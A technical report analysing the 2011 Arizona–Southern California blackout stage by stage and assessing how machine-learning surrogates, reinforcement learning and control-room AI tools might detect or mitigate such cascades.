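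The table applies this test to each stage of the blackout. It uses San Diego's load-shedding estimate throughout, although other companies may have been slower.

| Stage | Time available | Fastest manual remedy | Time left to detect, read and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the district's contingency warning to the loss of the Arizona line | 44 minutes | Start turbines, 10 minutes | About 34 minutes |
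| To the loss of the Coachella Valley transformers | 37 seconds | Shed load, at least 2 minutes | None |
| To the loss of the Ramon transformer | 3 minutes 54 seconds | Shed load, 2 to 2.5 minutes | About a minute and a half |
| Until the current on Path 44 crossed the San Onofre threshold | 5 minutes 45 seconds | Shed load, 2 to 2.5 minutes | More than 3 minutes |
| To the separation of San Diego | 26 seconds | Shed load, at least 2 minutes | None |

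### The 44 minutes before the fault

At about 14:43, the district's real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) calculated that if one Coachella Valley transformer failed, the other would carry about 139% of its normal rating, well above the relay setting of about 127%.

The program showed this result as a colour code on a page that operators had to open themselves, with no audible alarm or pop-up warning. The operator on duty did not open the page. An ordinary alarm would have alerted the operator with half an hour to spare. After the blackout, the district told its operators to keep the results on screen at all times and began working with a vendor on an audible alarm.

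The warning was about losing a transformer, but the cascade began with the loss of a line in Arizona. A rough calculation, not the investigators' own, suggests that acting on the warning would probably have helped anyway. Each transformer was at 83% of its normal rating. To bring the predicted 139% down to 127%, operators would have had to cut that load to about 76%. The loss of the Arizona line then added 47 percentage points, which would have taken the transformers to about 123%. That is above their emergency rating of 110% but just below the relay setting, so they would have stayed in service while operators worked to reduce the load.

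The investigators simulated a larger correction, adding 600 MW of generation at the Imperial Valley substation, where the Arizona corridor meets the networks of San Diego and the district, and removing 600 MW in Arizona. This cut the flow on the Hassayampa–North Gila line by 20% before the fault. When the line tripped, the Coachella Valley transformers reached about 111% of their normal rating instead of 130%. If the effect is roughly proportional, a shift of about 100 MW would have lowered their loading to the relay setting, and 200 MW would have left a margin of about three percentage points.

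The investigators did not suggest that any particular company could have shifted generation from Arizona to the Mexican border that day. A Mexican power plant of about the right size connects to the Imperial Valley substation, but it was out for maintenance. The district could have started its own turbines without asking anyone, but the shift would have required several companies to cooperate or an order from the reliability coordinator, WECC.

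### What the other control rooms were missing

Arizona Public Service (APS) had a state estimator and a real-time contingency analysis program, but neither was working. Its operators instead used a manual of failures that engineers had studied in advance. APS rewrote the manual every year and usually updated it several times in between, but it did not cover the loss of the Hassayampa–North Gila line with so many generators out for maintenance.

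The Western Area Power Administration's Lower Colorado office lost its real-time contingency analysis more than half an hour before the fault, when its state estimator stopped solving. WECC's analysis showed several places on the agency's network where the next failure would break a limit. But the agency had not told WECC that its tools were down, so WECC did not know it needed to pass the results on. A written rule requiring the agency to telephone WECC when it lost its tools would have been enough.

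The district's RTCA worked, but its model ended one or two buses beyond the district's borders. The model replaced the Arizona grid with an imaginary generator at the end of each connecting line. RTCA could not test the loss of the Hassayampa–North Gila line because the line was not in the model. CAISO's view of the district ended at the El Centro substation, so its operators could not see the Coachella Valley transformers trip.

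Some of the missing information was public. The district's plan for 8 September assumed that the Mexican plant would be running, although CAISO had posted the outage on its website. The plan also relied on an earlier study instead of a new calculation for that day, and its model showed the Arizona line carrying about 270 MW less than it was when it tripped.

WECC's model covered the whole western grid, including the Coachella Valley transformers. But WECC had not marked them for active monitoring in its next-day studies, because their lower-voltage side was below the 100-kilovolt threshold that usually defines the bulk grid and the district had not raised any concern about them. WECC's study for 8 September also used inaccurate forecasts of how much power utilities would trade. When WECC reran the study after the blackout with the actual trades, its standard software predicted that losing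 the Arizona line would push the transformers past their trip point.

That result benefits from hindsight, since nobody had the actual trades the day before. But most utilities sent WECC their schedules by hand at 10:00 and did not update them later. More frequent updates would have narrowed the gap.

FERC's *Staff Report on the Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012), a summary for the agency's commissioners, recommends that grid companies share more data, monitor constantly for possible failures and communicate better. It says the companies might have avoided the cascade if they had known about conditions outside their own networks. None of these measures requires machine learning, and a machine-learning tool that relied on the Imperial Irrigation District's data would also have lacked information about Arizona.

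### Would the district have acted on the warning?

An alarm might not have changed what the district did. On several days that summer, its RTCA had predicted that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other, but the district did not reduce the loading beforehand on any of them. It planned to start turbines after the first transformer failed. The investigators accepted that the operator had not seen the result on 8 September, but found no sign that the district would have acted in advance if he had.

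The plan would have worked on most of those days, because the predicted overload was small enough that turbines could have started before the relay tripped the second transformer. The investigators found at least two days when it would not have worked. Nothing failed on the first, and the second was 8 September, the day of the cascade.

Operators might have learned to ignore an alarm that sounded on all of those days. The information needed to tell the dangerous days from the others already existed. The relay's time curve shows how long the second transformer would last at the predicted loading. If that is less than the 10 minutes a turbine needs to start, operators would have to start it before anything fails. A short conventional program could make this comparison after every RTCA run, and a written procedure could specify the operator's response.

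In 2014 FERC approved a settlement in which the district agreed to a civil penalty of $12 million.

### The first 40 seconds

Operators could not have saved the Coachella Valley transformers manually once the Arizona line had tripped. Even a control room that ran its contingency analysis every five minutes would probably not have started a new run before the transformers were lost. Three seconds after the line tripped, the load on the transformers also exceeded what the metering equipment could measure accurately, so neither the district nor WECC could tell how severe the overload was.

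A higher relay setting would have given operators more time. Under a NERC standard for larger equipment, relays should let a transformer carry at least 150% of its nameplate rating, or 115% of its highest emergency rating if that is greater. The investigators concluded that with such a setting, the 130% load would not have reached the trip point, and operators might have had time to prevent the cascade. The district had chosen a cautious setting because the transformers were rare and expensive.

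The district later said it would raise the setting to 150%. But it also corrected the mistaken setting on the Ramon transformer, lowering it from 207% to the intended 120%, which matched its records. Ramon would now trip sooner, leaving operators less time, and the investigators warned that this increased the risk of another cascade.

Better information in this window could have helped later by correcting the estimate that the Arizona line would be back within minutes. APS's operators could not see the phase angle across the open line, but the substations at both ends were still live. Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and phase angle many times a second with GPS timing, can measure the angle at each end, and a computer can then subtract one from the other. APS, CAISO and Southern California Edison already had some of these devices but had not yet built them into their control-room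 tools.

With the angle on screen, APS could have told WECC that the line would not return until a large amount of generation had been shifted. WECC would then have had no reason to wait. It would still have had to decide what to do, but with 10 minutes left instead of the about three that remained at 15:35, when APS was still working on the capacitors. APS has since raised its relay's reclosing limit from 60 to 70 degrees, still just below the 72 degrees of 8 September.

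### Four minutes to save the Ramon transformer

The district had foreseen the loss of Ramon in its plan for the day, so it did not need a prediction at this stage. But it had no remedy faster than its 10-minute turbines.

Operators might have been able to shed load in the northern part of the district fast enough. If they could shed load as quickly as San Diego, they would have had about a minute and a half to notice the problem and decide. That is too little time to work out a plan, but probably enough to follow a written instruction to disconnect certain circuits as soon as both transformers trip. Automatic protection disconnected 444 MW in the collapse that followed, so a smaller, deliberate cut might have left fewer customers without power.

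An automatic scheme would have been even safer, since operators had those four minutes only because the relay was set incorrectly. An AI tool that took the relay settings from the district's records would have calculated the wrong deadline.

### Could San Diego have shed enough load?

The current on Path 44 crossed the San Onofre scheme's 8,000-amp trigger at 15:37:55. To finish shedding load by then, San Diego's operators would have had to start by about 15:35:25, when the current was still around 7,200 amps. They would therefore have had to cut off customers before the current reached the trigger.

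Whether 240 MW would have been enough depends on how much it would have reduced the current on Path 44. The investigators did not calculate this, so this is a rough estimate. They put the 8,000-amp trigger at about 3,100 MW, which makes 240 MW about 620 amps, or about 600 using the 3,186 MW figure from CAISO's settlement. This assumes that the full 240 MW would have come off Path 44, which is reasonable for the last half minute, when nearly all of San Diego's imports flowed over it.

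| Time | Event | Recorded current | Estimated current with 240 MW shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:37:55 | El Centro–Pilot Knob line trips | 8,400 amps | 7,780 amps |
| 15:37:58 | S Line scheme trips generators in Mexico | 9,500 amps | 8,880 amps |
| 15:38:02 | S Line scheme opens the S Line | 8,700 amps | 8,080 amps |

Load shedding would have kept the current below the trigger at first. Three seconds later, the loss of the generators would have pushed it well above the trigger, and it would then have settled about 80 amps above it. The recorded currents are rounded to the nearest hundred amps, so this margin is too small to tell whether the final current would have exceeded the trigger. But the San Onofre relay acts more slowly when the current is only just above the trigger, so operators would probably have gained some time to disconnect more customers. Shedding about 270 MW would have brought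 the final current down to 8,000 amps, and a prudent operator would have shed more than that.

Two small generating units in San Diego could have contributed another 118 MW, or about 300 amps. By the same rough arithmetic, the two measures together would have brought the final current to about 7,780 amps. But the units needed 10 minutes to start, so CAISO would have had to order them within about 20 seconds of the Arizona line tripping, when Path 44 was still below its 2,500 MW limit. That is realistic only if a procedure already specifies which units to start when that line is lost.

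Where operators shed load also mattered. By 15:37:55, the southern part of the irrigation district depended on the S Line, so shedding load there would have reduced the flow on both the S Line and Path 44. Shedding enough could have kept the S Line scheme from tripping the generators. Cutting demand in San Diego would not have helped stop the scheme, which was reacting to the power flowing into the district.

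The investigators thought a formal procedure for shedding load promptly as the current approached 8,000 amps, together with training on that figure, might have prevented the separation. An alarm set at 7,000 amps would have sounded when Ramon tripped at 15:32:10. CAISO would then have had more than three minutes to decide on load shedding and telephone San Diego.

### The last 26 seconds

Once the current had crossed the trigger, only automatic equipment could act in time, and the outcome depended on how it was programmed. The investigators simulated several versions of the S Line scheme. In the version that only opened the line, Path 44 carried about 7,730 amps. The irrigation district would still have collapsed, but San Diego and Yuma would probably have kept their supply. When the scheme did nothing or tripped only the generators, the current stayed above 8,000 amps and San Diego would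 still have separated.

The result of 7,730 amps is only 3.4% below the trigger, and the investigators generally aimed to match important flows to within 5% or 10 megavolt-amperes. For Path 44, their model came within 1% of the measured flow just before the Coachella Valley transformers tripped. The investigators write in one passage that the San Onofre scheme "might not have operated" in this case, and in another that it would not have. The more cautious wording is better because the margin is so small.

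The investigators also simulated the day without the San Onofre scheme. San Diego kept its supply, with minor overloads near the nuclear plant. In another simulation, the scheme operated by mistake on a day with no other failures. That alone could black out San Diego and Baja California when demand on San Diego Gas & Electric's network exceeded about 3,500 MW, as it had for 851 hours in 2010. They recommended that CAISO and Edison check this risk promptly and consider switching the scheme off in the meantime.

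Engineers could have run these simulations with existing software years before the blackout. The equipment for a less drastic response also existed. San Diego's automatic load shedding took little more than a second, but it responded to low frequency, which appeared only after the city had lost its connection to the north. A remedial action scheme could have acted before the separation by shedding a few hundred megawatts when the current on Path 44 came close to 8,000 amps. The scheme would have needed only a simple rule, although engineers would have had to study its side effects.

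### What could AI have added?

AI might have helped most by connecting facts that different people held. In January 2011, a draft study for CFE, the Mexican utility, suggested that failures on the high-voltage grid could push power through the district's 92-kilovolt network, including the Coachella Valley transformers. The district had a copy of the study. Its plan for the day described what would follow if both transformers tripped, its RTCA showed how easily losing one could trip the other, and CAISO's website listed the Mexican plant as unavailable. A program that searched these sources every morning might have prompted an engineer to ask what would happen if the Arizona line failed.

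It would have needed access to them, though. WECC had drafted a confidentiality agreement so that grid companies could exchange data, but fewer than 30 of about 100 organisations had signed the agreement when the investigators finished their report in 2012. With the data, a conventional simulation of the whole region would have answered the question more reliably than a search through documents.

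AI could also plausibly help rank alarms, since WECC's operators had more than they could follow, but their system already sorted alarms into eight groups by importance and sounded the top two aloud. The operator noticed the alarms for the loss of the Arizona line, in the first group, and for the Coachella Valley transformers, in the second. He had no warning that Path 44 was approaching a trigger at 8,000 amps. An AI tool could have warned him only if somebody had entered the trigger into its data, and an ordinary alarm set to the same trigger would then have been enough.

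AI would have had its best chance of helping between 15:32 and 15:37, when operators had a few minutes to act, the network no longer resembled the one in their plans, and the right action depended on where they took it. A written procedure can tell operators to shed load in San Diego, but it can't cover every combination of lost lines and transformers. A program that compared many possible actions within seconds might have found that cutting demand in the south of the district would relieve two dangerous lines at once. It would have needed a current model of several companies' networks, the real relay settings and the rules of both automatic schemes, and no control room had all of these on 8 September 2011.

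## Can machine learning predict and stop a cascade?

Researchers have built programs that estimate the effect of an outage in milliseconds, and others that choose actions during a simulated cascade. Nearly all the published results come from test grids, many of them far smaller than the network that failed in 2011.

### How a surrogate model imitates the power flow

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model trained to imitate a slower physical simulation. In contingency screening, that simulation is the AC power flow calculation. Developers run the solver on thousands of grid states, then train the model to reproduce the results. The inputs are the demand and generation at each bus and the properties of each line, and the outputs are voltages and phase angles. The trained model computes these in one pass, without the solver's repeated corrections.

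Many recent surrogates are graph neural networks, whose connections match the layout of the grid. Each bus is described by a set of numbers, and each layer of the network updates them using the numbers for the neighboring lines and buses. After five layers, the numbers at a bus reflect conditions up to five lines away. If a line trips, the program removes that link and runs the same network on the new layout. But a line trip can shift power to distant equipment, so some models add a step that shares information across the whole grid at once.

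*Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (Rahman and Kekatos, 2026) shows how to model the loss of a line using an ordinary neural network trained only on the intact grid. The method models the lost line as still in service, with extra power added at one end and removed at the other to cancel the line's flow.

Suppose the three-line grid from the earlier example carries 1,000 megawatts (MW) and loses line A. The intact-grid model puts 500 MW on A, so the program adds 500 MW to the transfer. The model then puts 750 MW on A, so the program adds 750 MW instead of 500, which raises the flow on A to 875 MW. The added amount continues to rise towards 1,000 MW. At that point, the pretended transfer is 2,000 MW and the model puts 500 MW on each of lines B and C, which is the correct flow after the loss of A.

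The error halves with each pass because A carries half of any transfer between its ends. This share is the factor Hₖₖ from the outage formula. Rahman and Kekatos proved, under the DC approximation, that the method converges whenever Hₖₖ is below 1, meaning the power has another route. It converges slowly if the other routes are weak. With a technique to speed it up, the method converged within 20 passes for every tested outage on a 6,717-bus synthetic Texas grid.

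### Speed and accuracy

Across 1.6 million cases, the Texas model was much faster than Newton-Raphson, the standard method for solving the AC power flow. It was slower than the DC approximation but more accurate. Part of its speed came from hardware, since the neural network ran on a powerful graphics processor and the conventional solvers ran on an ordinary processor.

*GENCO* (2026) reports that a graph-based model from IBM runs up to 30 times as fast as Newton-Raphson but takes about twice as long as the DC approximation. The evaluation included SCADA data from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec as well as test grids.

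The speedup can be larger when the original simulation is slow. *A Machine Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks* (2026) describes a 118-bus grid linked to a communications network. Simulating 10,446 contingencies took 228.5 seconds, while the surrogate took 1.44 seconds, nearly all of it spent preparing inputs. At those rates, evaluating all 14.7 million combinations of three losses would take about 89 hours by simulation and 34 minutes with the surrogate.

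Accuracy is harder to summarise because a good average can hide a very large error on one line. *PhyPro-FM* (Yang, Sheng et al., 2026) compared several models on outages absent from the training data. The table gives the results for single outages on a 3,012-bus grid, converted to megawatts at the customary 100 MW per unit.

| Method | Average error in line flow | Largest error in each case, averaged over all cases |
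|---|---|---|
| DC power flow | 78 MW | 21,200 MW |
| GENCO | 85 MW | 4,140 MW |
| GridSFM, from Microsoft | 18 MW | 2,270 MW |
| PhyPro-FM | 0.3 MW | 6 MW |

The huge errors arise mainly on very short connections with almost no reactance. In the DC formula, a reactance of 0.0001 turns an angle error of 0.001 radians into a flow error of 10 units, or 1,000 MW. PhyPro-FM avoids this by calculating the flow on such a connection from the power entering and leaving the bus at one end. Yang and colleagues also penalised errors in line flow when training PhyPro-FM but not when training the competing models, which probably widened the gap.

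PhyPro-FM also takes earlier snapshots of the same network as input. Any grid company has such snapshots from normal operation, but may have none that resemble a network that has just lost six lines.

In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested GENCO on a 118-bus grid after removing up to five lines. A version with extra training on that grid remained more accurate than the DC approximation, although its error grew by up to 5.5 times. The general version was less accurate than the DC approximation on every altered grid. Neither version outputs a warning when its answer is poor.

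Some developers correct the prediction afterwards. *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025) adds a linear step that brings the predicted flows closer to a physical balance. The paper reports only a moderate loss of accuracy over 100 random single-line outages. Its stress test used demand at 120 to 150% of normal, but the training data already covered 0 to 200%, so the test doesn't show how the method handles demand outside its training range.

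### Why a 99% detection rate is not enough

Operators need to know how many dangerous cases a screening model would miss, which average flow error doesn't measure. The usual measure is recall, the share of real violations that the model finds. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) reports 98% recall for voltage violations on grids of 57 to 300 buses, with up to three lines out. Its model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the result for a new case from its similarity to known cases.

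A recall of 98% or 99% sounds high, but the contingency lists are long. *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites a figure of more than 10,000 contingencies every five minutes at MISO, the grid operator whose tools failed in 2003. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, and that a surrogate flags 99% of the dangerous cases and 1% of the safe ones. An average run would then give these results:

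| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Safe cases | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |

About 100 of the 110 flags are false alarms. The surrogate misses an average of only 0.1 dangerous cases per run, but that adds up to about 29 misses over the day's 288 runs. Because the grid changes little in the five minutes between runs, a surrogate that misses a dangerous outage in one run will probably miss it in the next. The 29 misses could therefore all be the same outage, which would stay hidden for almost two and a half hours.

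A full solver can easily identify the false alarms. At 10 milliseconds per case, it can check all 110 flagged cases in about a second, compared with 100 seconds for the whole list. But it can't correct a miss, because it never receives the missed case.

Using a surrogate to rank cases is therefore safer than using it to pass or fail them. The solver can check the 500 highest-ranked cases in five seconds, and it then misses a dangerous one only if the surrogate ranked it below 500th. With more time, it can check further down the list. MISO's conventional software already checks the entire list of single losses, so ranking matters more for pairs and larger combinations.

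### Can a screen limit what it misses?

*Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) presents a classifier designed never to label an insecure grid as secure. According to the paper, a false alarm may only make operators more cautious, while a miss could lead to a cascade. The guarantee applies to the DC approximation, so it does not cover voltage problems.

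Another approach is to check the screen while it runs. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) studies a conventional screen based on line outage distribution factors. On a heavily stressed 1,354-bus grid, about a third of the outages that the screen skipped as safe would have overloaded a line. A 10% safety margin made no difference. That a simple linear method failed under stress is a reason to look for better surrogates, but machine-learning models need the same check.

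Manoharan addresses this by running the full solver on a random sample of cases in every round, whatever the screen predicts. If too many of the sampled cases that the screen would skip have violations, the program sends more cases to the solver. The method cut the number of full solutions by 29 to 75%, and at most about 1.2% of the unchecked cases were dangerous. The guarantee does not depend on how good the screen is, so the method would also work with a neural network as the screen.

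To guarantee that at most a share α of the skipped cases are dangerous, with a probability δ of being wrong, the program must find no violations in a sample of at least

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

skipped cases. For α of 5% and δ of 10%, that is 45 cases. But in the list of 10,000, only 0.1% of the cases are dangerous. A screen that skipped the entire list would easily meet the 5% limit and miss all ten of them. Lowering α to one in 10,000 would require a sample of about 23,000 cases, more than twice the length of the list. The method is therefore most useful when many outages are dangerous, as they were in two of Manoharan's three test grids. It gives much less protection on a day when a few dangerous outages are hidden among thousands of harmless ones.

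### Searching for dangerous combinations

Even ranking every combination of several outages can take too long. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, train a program to propose dangerous combinations directly. A graph neural network, trained only on the intact grid and single outages, first scores random combinations. The highest-scoring combinations are used to train a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a list of lines to remove. A full AC power flow calculation then checks each proposal.

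On a 39-bus grid, checking every combination of six outages took 197 minutes, while generating and checking a shortlist took about half a second. Across four test grids of up to 118 buses, about 90% of the shortlisted combinations were in the high-severity range. On the 118-bus grid, the 200 shortlisted combinations were on average more than twice as severe as 200 random ones.

If each proposal has a probability p of being severe, a shortlist of B independent proposals has a (1 − p)ᴮ chance of including no severe case. If p is 10%, 44 proposals are enough to bring that chance below 1%. Even when the list includes a severe combination, the next real failure may be a different one.

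Mai and colleagues calculate severity by adding the largest change in flow on any line to the largest voltage deviation, without comparing the flow with the line's rating. For the loss of the Arizona line in 2011, their score would have reflected the large rise in flow on Path 44 and given little weight to the overloaded Coachella Valley transformers.

### Influence graphs

Screening covers the first step of a cascade, and an influence graph describes the steps that follow. Each node represents a line, and an arrow from line i to line j gives the estimated probability that j trips in the next stage after i trips. Researchers estimate these probabilities from outage records or simulated cascades. The arrows can join lines that are far apart on the map, as successive outages often are.

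Suppose the arrows from line A to lines B and C have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. An outage of A then causes an average of 0.3 further outages in the next stage. Planners can use this single-line version of λ to find where an upgrade or a better relay setting would do most to stop outages spreading. However, because the probabilities are fixed, the graph gives the same forecast on a mild night as on a hot afternoon.

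Zhou and colleagues extended the idea by including the status of every line and how heavily loaded it is. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score after each one, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher totals. After each stage of a cascade, their program can disconnect one line or do nothing. The score for a stage is

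R = −C − 100F − αD − 100(1 − e^(−0.01N)) − ΔL/L

C is 1 if the cascade continues, F is 1 if the power flow has no solution, and D is 1 if the program disconnects a line. The constant α is a small penalty for disconnecting a line, N is the number of new line outages, and ΔL/L is the share of demand lost in that stage.

Deliberately disconnecting a line can relieve an overloaded route. In 2011, for example, opening the S Line without tripping any generators would probably have relieved Path 44.

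Zhou and colleagues trained the program on grids of 14 and 118 buses, then ran 1,000 cascades on each with random starting conditions. On the larger grid, the program clearly reduced the number of stages and line outages compared with doing nothing, but it reduced load shedding only slightly. The scoring helps explain this, since it deducts one point for losing all the demand in a stage, about as much as for losing a single line, unless the power flow also fails to solve. An operator would give much more weight to keeping customers supplied.

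### Learning to run a simulated grid

Much of the work on learned grid control grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. Entrants' programs run a simulated grid in five-minute steps, usually for days at a time, and fail if they can no longer supply demand. The first grid had 14 substations, and later ones had up to 118. In a 2020 competition, an automated opponent disconnected lines.

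The competitions focused on switching inside substations, which, unlike redispatch, redirects power at almost no cost. Choosing a switching action is difficult because there are so many options. A substation with two busbars and six connected elements has 32 arrangements, so ten such substations have about a million billion combinations. Several successful entrants took no action until a line neared its limit, then tried a short list of actions in the simulator before choosing one.

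The simulator, Grid2Op, is free to use, and many researchers now build on it, including Zhou and colleagues. A competition ranks entrants against one another, so winning it does not show that a learned program is better than a conventional optimiser.

### Comparing actions before taking one

*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) presents a graph neural network that predicts the effects of different actions after an outage. The network takes the state of a 14-substation Grid2Op grid after the outage and one proposed action, which may be a redispatch, the reconnection of a line or doing nothing. It then predicts several outcomes over five steps, including the loading of every line, which lines trip and the risk of total failure.

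To train a model, Liu and Tian replayed 2,860 post-outage situations eight times each, changing only the first action, so any difference between the eight results came from that action. The model picked the better of two redispatch options 81% of the time. When they hid the action from the model, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

They then put the model in control of the simulated grid. At each step, the model carried out the available action it rated safest. They also tested a planner that evaluated the same actions with an exact simulation.

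| Result over 90 episodes | Doing nothing | Learned model | Exact simulation of the same candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in total failure | 48 | 11 | 10 |
| Cascade rate | 51.1% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Average actions per episode | 0 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The learned model came within one failure of exact simulation and took half as many actions. It caused no failures in the 42 episodes that the grid would have survived anyway, but with so few episodes the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 7%.

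In one of the paper's examples, a line was carrying 180% of its limit, and the model correctly recommended reconnecting another line, which brought the highest loading down to 87%. But the model had predicted 173% for that action and between 174 and 177% for the alternatives. The predicted loading for the right choice was only 1.4 percentage points lower than for the next best option, while the model's average error was 3.7 points. An operator who saw those figures would have had little reason to follow the recommendation.

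Exact simulation is a useful benchmark, but it was limited to the same few candidates. A conventional optimiser searches the full range of generator outputs for the cheapest or smallest change that keeps every flow within its limit. With the DC approximation, redispatch becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even for large grids. Zhou and colleagues argue that optimisation with detailed models may be too slow in an emergency, which is plausible, but they did not test it. *GENCO* reports solutions up to 81 times faster than IPOPT, a widely used optimiser, but the task was finding economical generator settings, not stopping a cascade.

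An optimiser can also cause harm if it lacks the right constraints. Manoharan let one minimise cost without an N-1 requirement on a heavily loaded 300-bus grid. The share of single outages that would have overloaded a line rose from 30% to 61%.

### Changing how easily lines carry power

In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a faster kind of action, adjusting the admittance of power lines. Admittance is the inverse of impedance, so raising a line's admittance draws more power onto it. Electronic devices can adjust it within a fraction of a second. Some of these devices are adjustable versions of the series capacitors that the technician in Arizona was trying to isolate in 2011.

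The test grid was a simplified British network with 54 buses and 114 lines. After a line fault, a graph neural network receives the state of the grid and the location of the fault. It decides once which lines to adjust and by how much. The simulation then follows the swing equation for each bus i,

mᵢθ̈ᵢ + γᵢθ̇ᵢ = Pᵢ + Σⱼ VᵢVⱼYᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the phase angle, each dot means a rate of change, mᵢ is inertia, γᵢ is damping, Pᵢ is generation minus demand, V is voltage and Yᵢⱼ is the admittance of the line between i and j. The equation captures the swings between generators that a steady-state power flow leaves out.

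Across 105 single-line faults, the controller reduced frequency fluctuations in the first ten seconds by an average of 53% compared with no control. This measure uses squared deviations, so the typical deviation shrank by about 31%. Park and colleagues trained the controller on the same faults, so the result doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

They also found that devices on five well-chosen lines gave most of the benefit, which matters because they put the cost of each device at about $20 million. They compared their method for choosing locations with a conventional ranking based on how power transfers divide among lines. The conventional ranking needed about 100 devices to match what their best ranking achieved with 35. They did not compare their control method with a conventional controller or optimiser.

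### How close are these simulations to 2011?

The studies that choose actions leave out much of what made the Southwest blackout hard to stop.

| Study | Control compared with | Relays | Voltage collapse | Bad data or human delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Doing nothing | Overloaded lines trip at random, with a higher chance at higher loading | Only as a power flow with no solution | Neither |
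| Liu and Tian | Doing nothing and exact simulation of the same candidates | The simulator's general overload rule | Only as a power flow with no solution | Neither |
| Park and colleagues | No control | None | None, because voltages are fixed | Neither |

Timing is the most obvious mismatch. Zhou and colleagues assume 10 to 20 minutes between stages, but the whole 2011 cascade took 11 minutes. Grid2Op normally advances in five-minute steps and by default lets a moderately overloaded line stay connected for more than one step, but the Coachella Valley transformers tripped after less than 40 seconds. A program trained with those rules could learn to wait when it needs to act immediately.

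The rules for tripping are also too general. In the model that Zhou and colleagues used, a line at 130% of its limit has a 60% chance of tripping at each stage. In 2011, the same loading was certain to trip the Coachella Valley transformers but would have left the Ramon transformer in service, because their relays had different settings. None of the three studies includes anything like the S Line scheme, so a program trained in those simulations could propose a plan that relied on generators the scheme would trip.

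These models also represent voltage collapse poorly. A steady-state power flow calculation can fail to find a solution for a collapsing grid, but it doesn't simulate the stalling motors and automatic disconnections that followed the loss of the Ramon transformer, or their effect on neighbouring networks. The model Park and colleagues used simulates changes over time, but it can't represent falling voltage.

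The simulated programs also receive complete and correct measurements, and their actions take effect immediately. The control rooms of 2011 had neither advantage.

Shedding load was also the only manual remedy fast enough to help once the cascade had begun, and none of the three programs can choose it. Liu and Tian's program can reconnect lines, but Grid2Op does not check the phase angle across an open line before allowing it to be reconnected. A program that ignored the angle might have recommended reconnecting the Arizona line in 2011, when the angle made that impossible.

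A more demanding test would replay the events of 8 September 2011 with the measurements each control room had, the real relay settings and automatic schemes, and realistic delays for telephone calls and starting turbines. The test would let the program shed load, and would compare its results with those of a conventional optimiser that had the same data and the same few minutes.

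## Which AI tools have reached control rooms, and under what rules?

Few real control rooms use programs like those that choose actions in simulated grids. Grid companies have mostly used AI to make forecasts and sort information, not to choose switching or redispatch actions during an emergency.

NERC surveyed the industry for a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations and received 47 responses. Load forecasting was the furthest along, and generating switching orders was the least developed. A switching order is a list of steps like the one the technician in Arizona was following in 2011. The ranking is rough with so few responses, but it makes sense. A company can compare yesterday's forecast with actual demand every morning, and it holds reserves to cover the error. A wrong step in a switching order can immediately injure a worker or trip a line.

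### Tools in regular use

In August 2025, ERCOT listed two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much energy batteries hold and how much power large customers with flexible demand will draw. The other flags unusual spikes in market prices and unusual price differences between locations. Neither recommends actions in an emergency. ERCOT saw promise in language models as supporting tools under expert oversight, but warned that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

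Forecasts still matter for cascades because day-ahead contingency studies depend on them. In 2011, inaccurate forecasts of power trades helped hide the danger to the Coachella Valley transformers.

European operators have gone further towards using tools that recommend switching. The Dutch transmission operator TenneT has developed GridOptions, which proposes switching actions inside substations to relieve overloads forecast for the next day. Staff therefore have hours to check a proposal with conventional software, time that operators do not have during a cascade.

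### Trials with outage requests and alarms

California's grid operator, CAISO, has tested a language-model assistant called Genie. CAISO's staff process hundreds of outages a day, including requests to take lines or power plants out of service, and must check how each would affect the grid.

The software company OATI built Genie from several agents, AI programs that each do one part of the job, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. One agent picks out key terms in a request and flags discrepancies, another searches for similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries. In July 2025, CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time. OATI aimed to have them in the outage-management application by December 2025, but that target doesn't show that operators now rely on them.

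Outage review happens while there is still time to postpone maintenance or rearrange the grid, so a good assistant could help well before a cascade. But its searches could also leave out a document that matters. In OATI's example, an operator gets the three most relevant documents instead of hundreds. An operator who reads only those three will miss any problem described in a fourth. CAISO chose review time as its first measure of success, which would not reveal such an error. A better trial would also count the conflicts between outages that staff miss with and without the tool.

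Other developers are working on tools to help operators handle alarms. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) estimate that a crisis like the Texas winter storm of 2021 can produce more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one a second, compared with about 1,000 a day normally. Their employer, the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly NREL), is developing SEA-IT, a tool that groups alarms and suggests responses.

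*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) illustrates SEA-IT with an event in which many lines are down and measurements have stopped arriving. The tool offers to reset a data link, rerun the power flow and redispatch generation, each as a yes-or-no question. All three use the same format, even though rerunning the power flow is harmless and redispatching generation while measurements are missing could overload a line.

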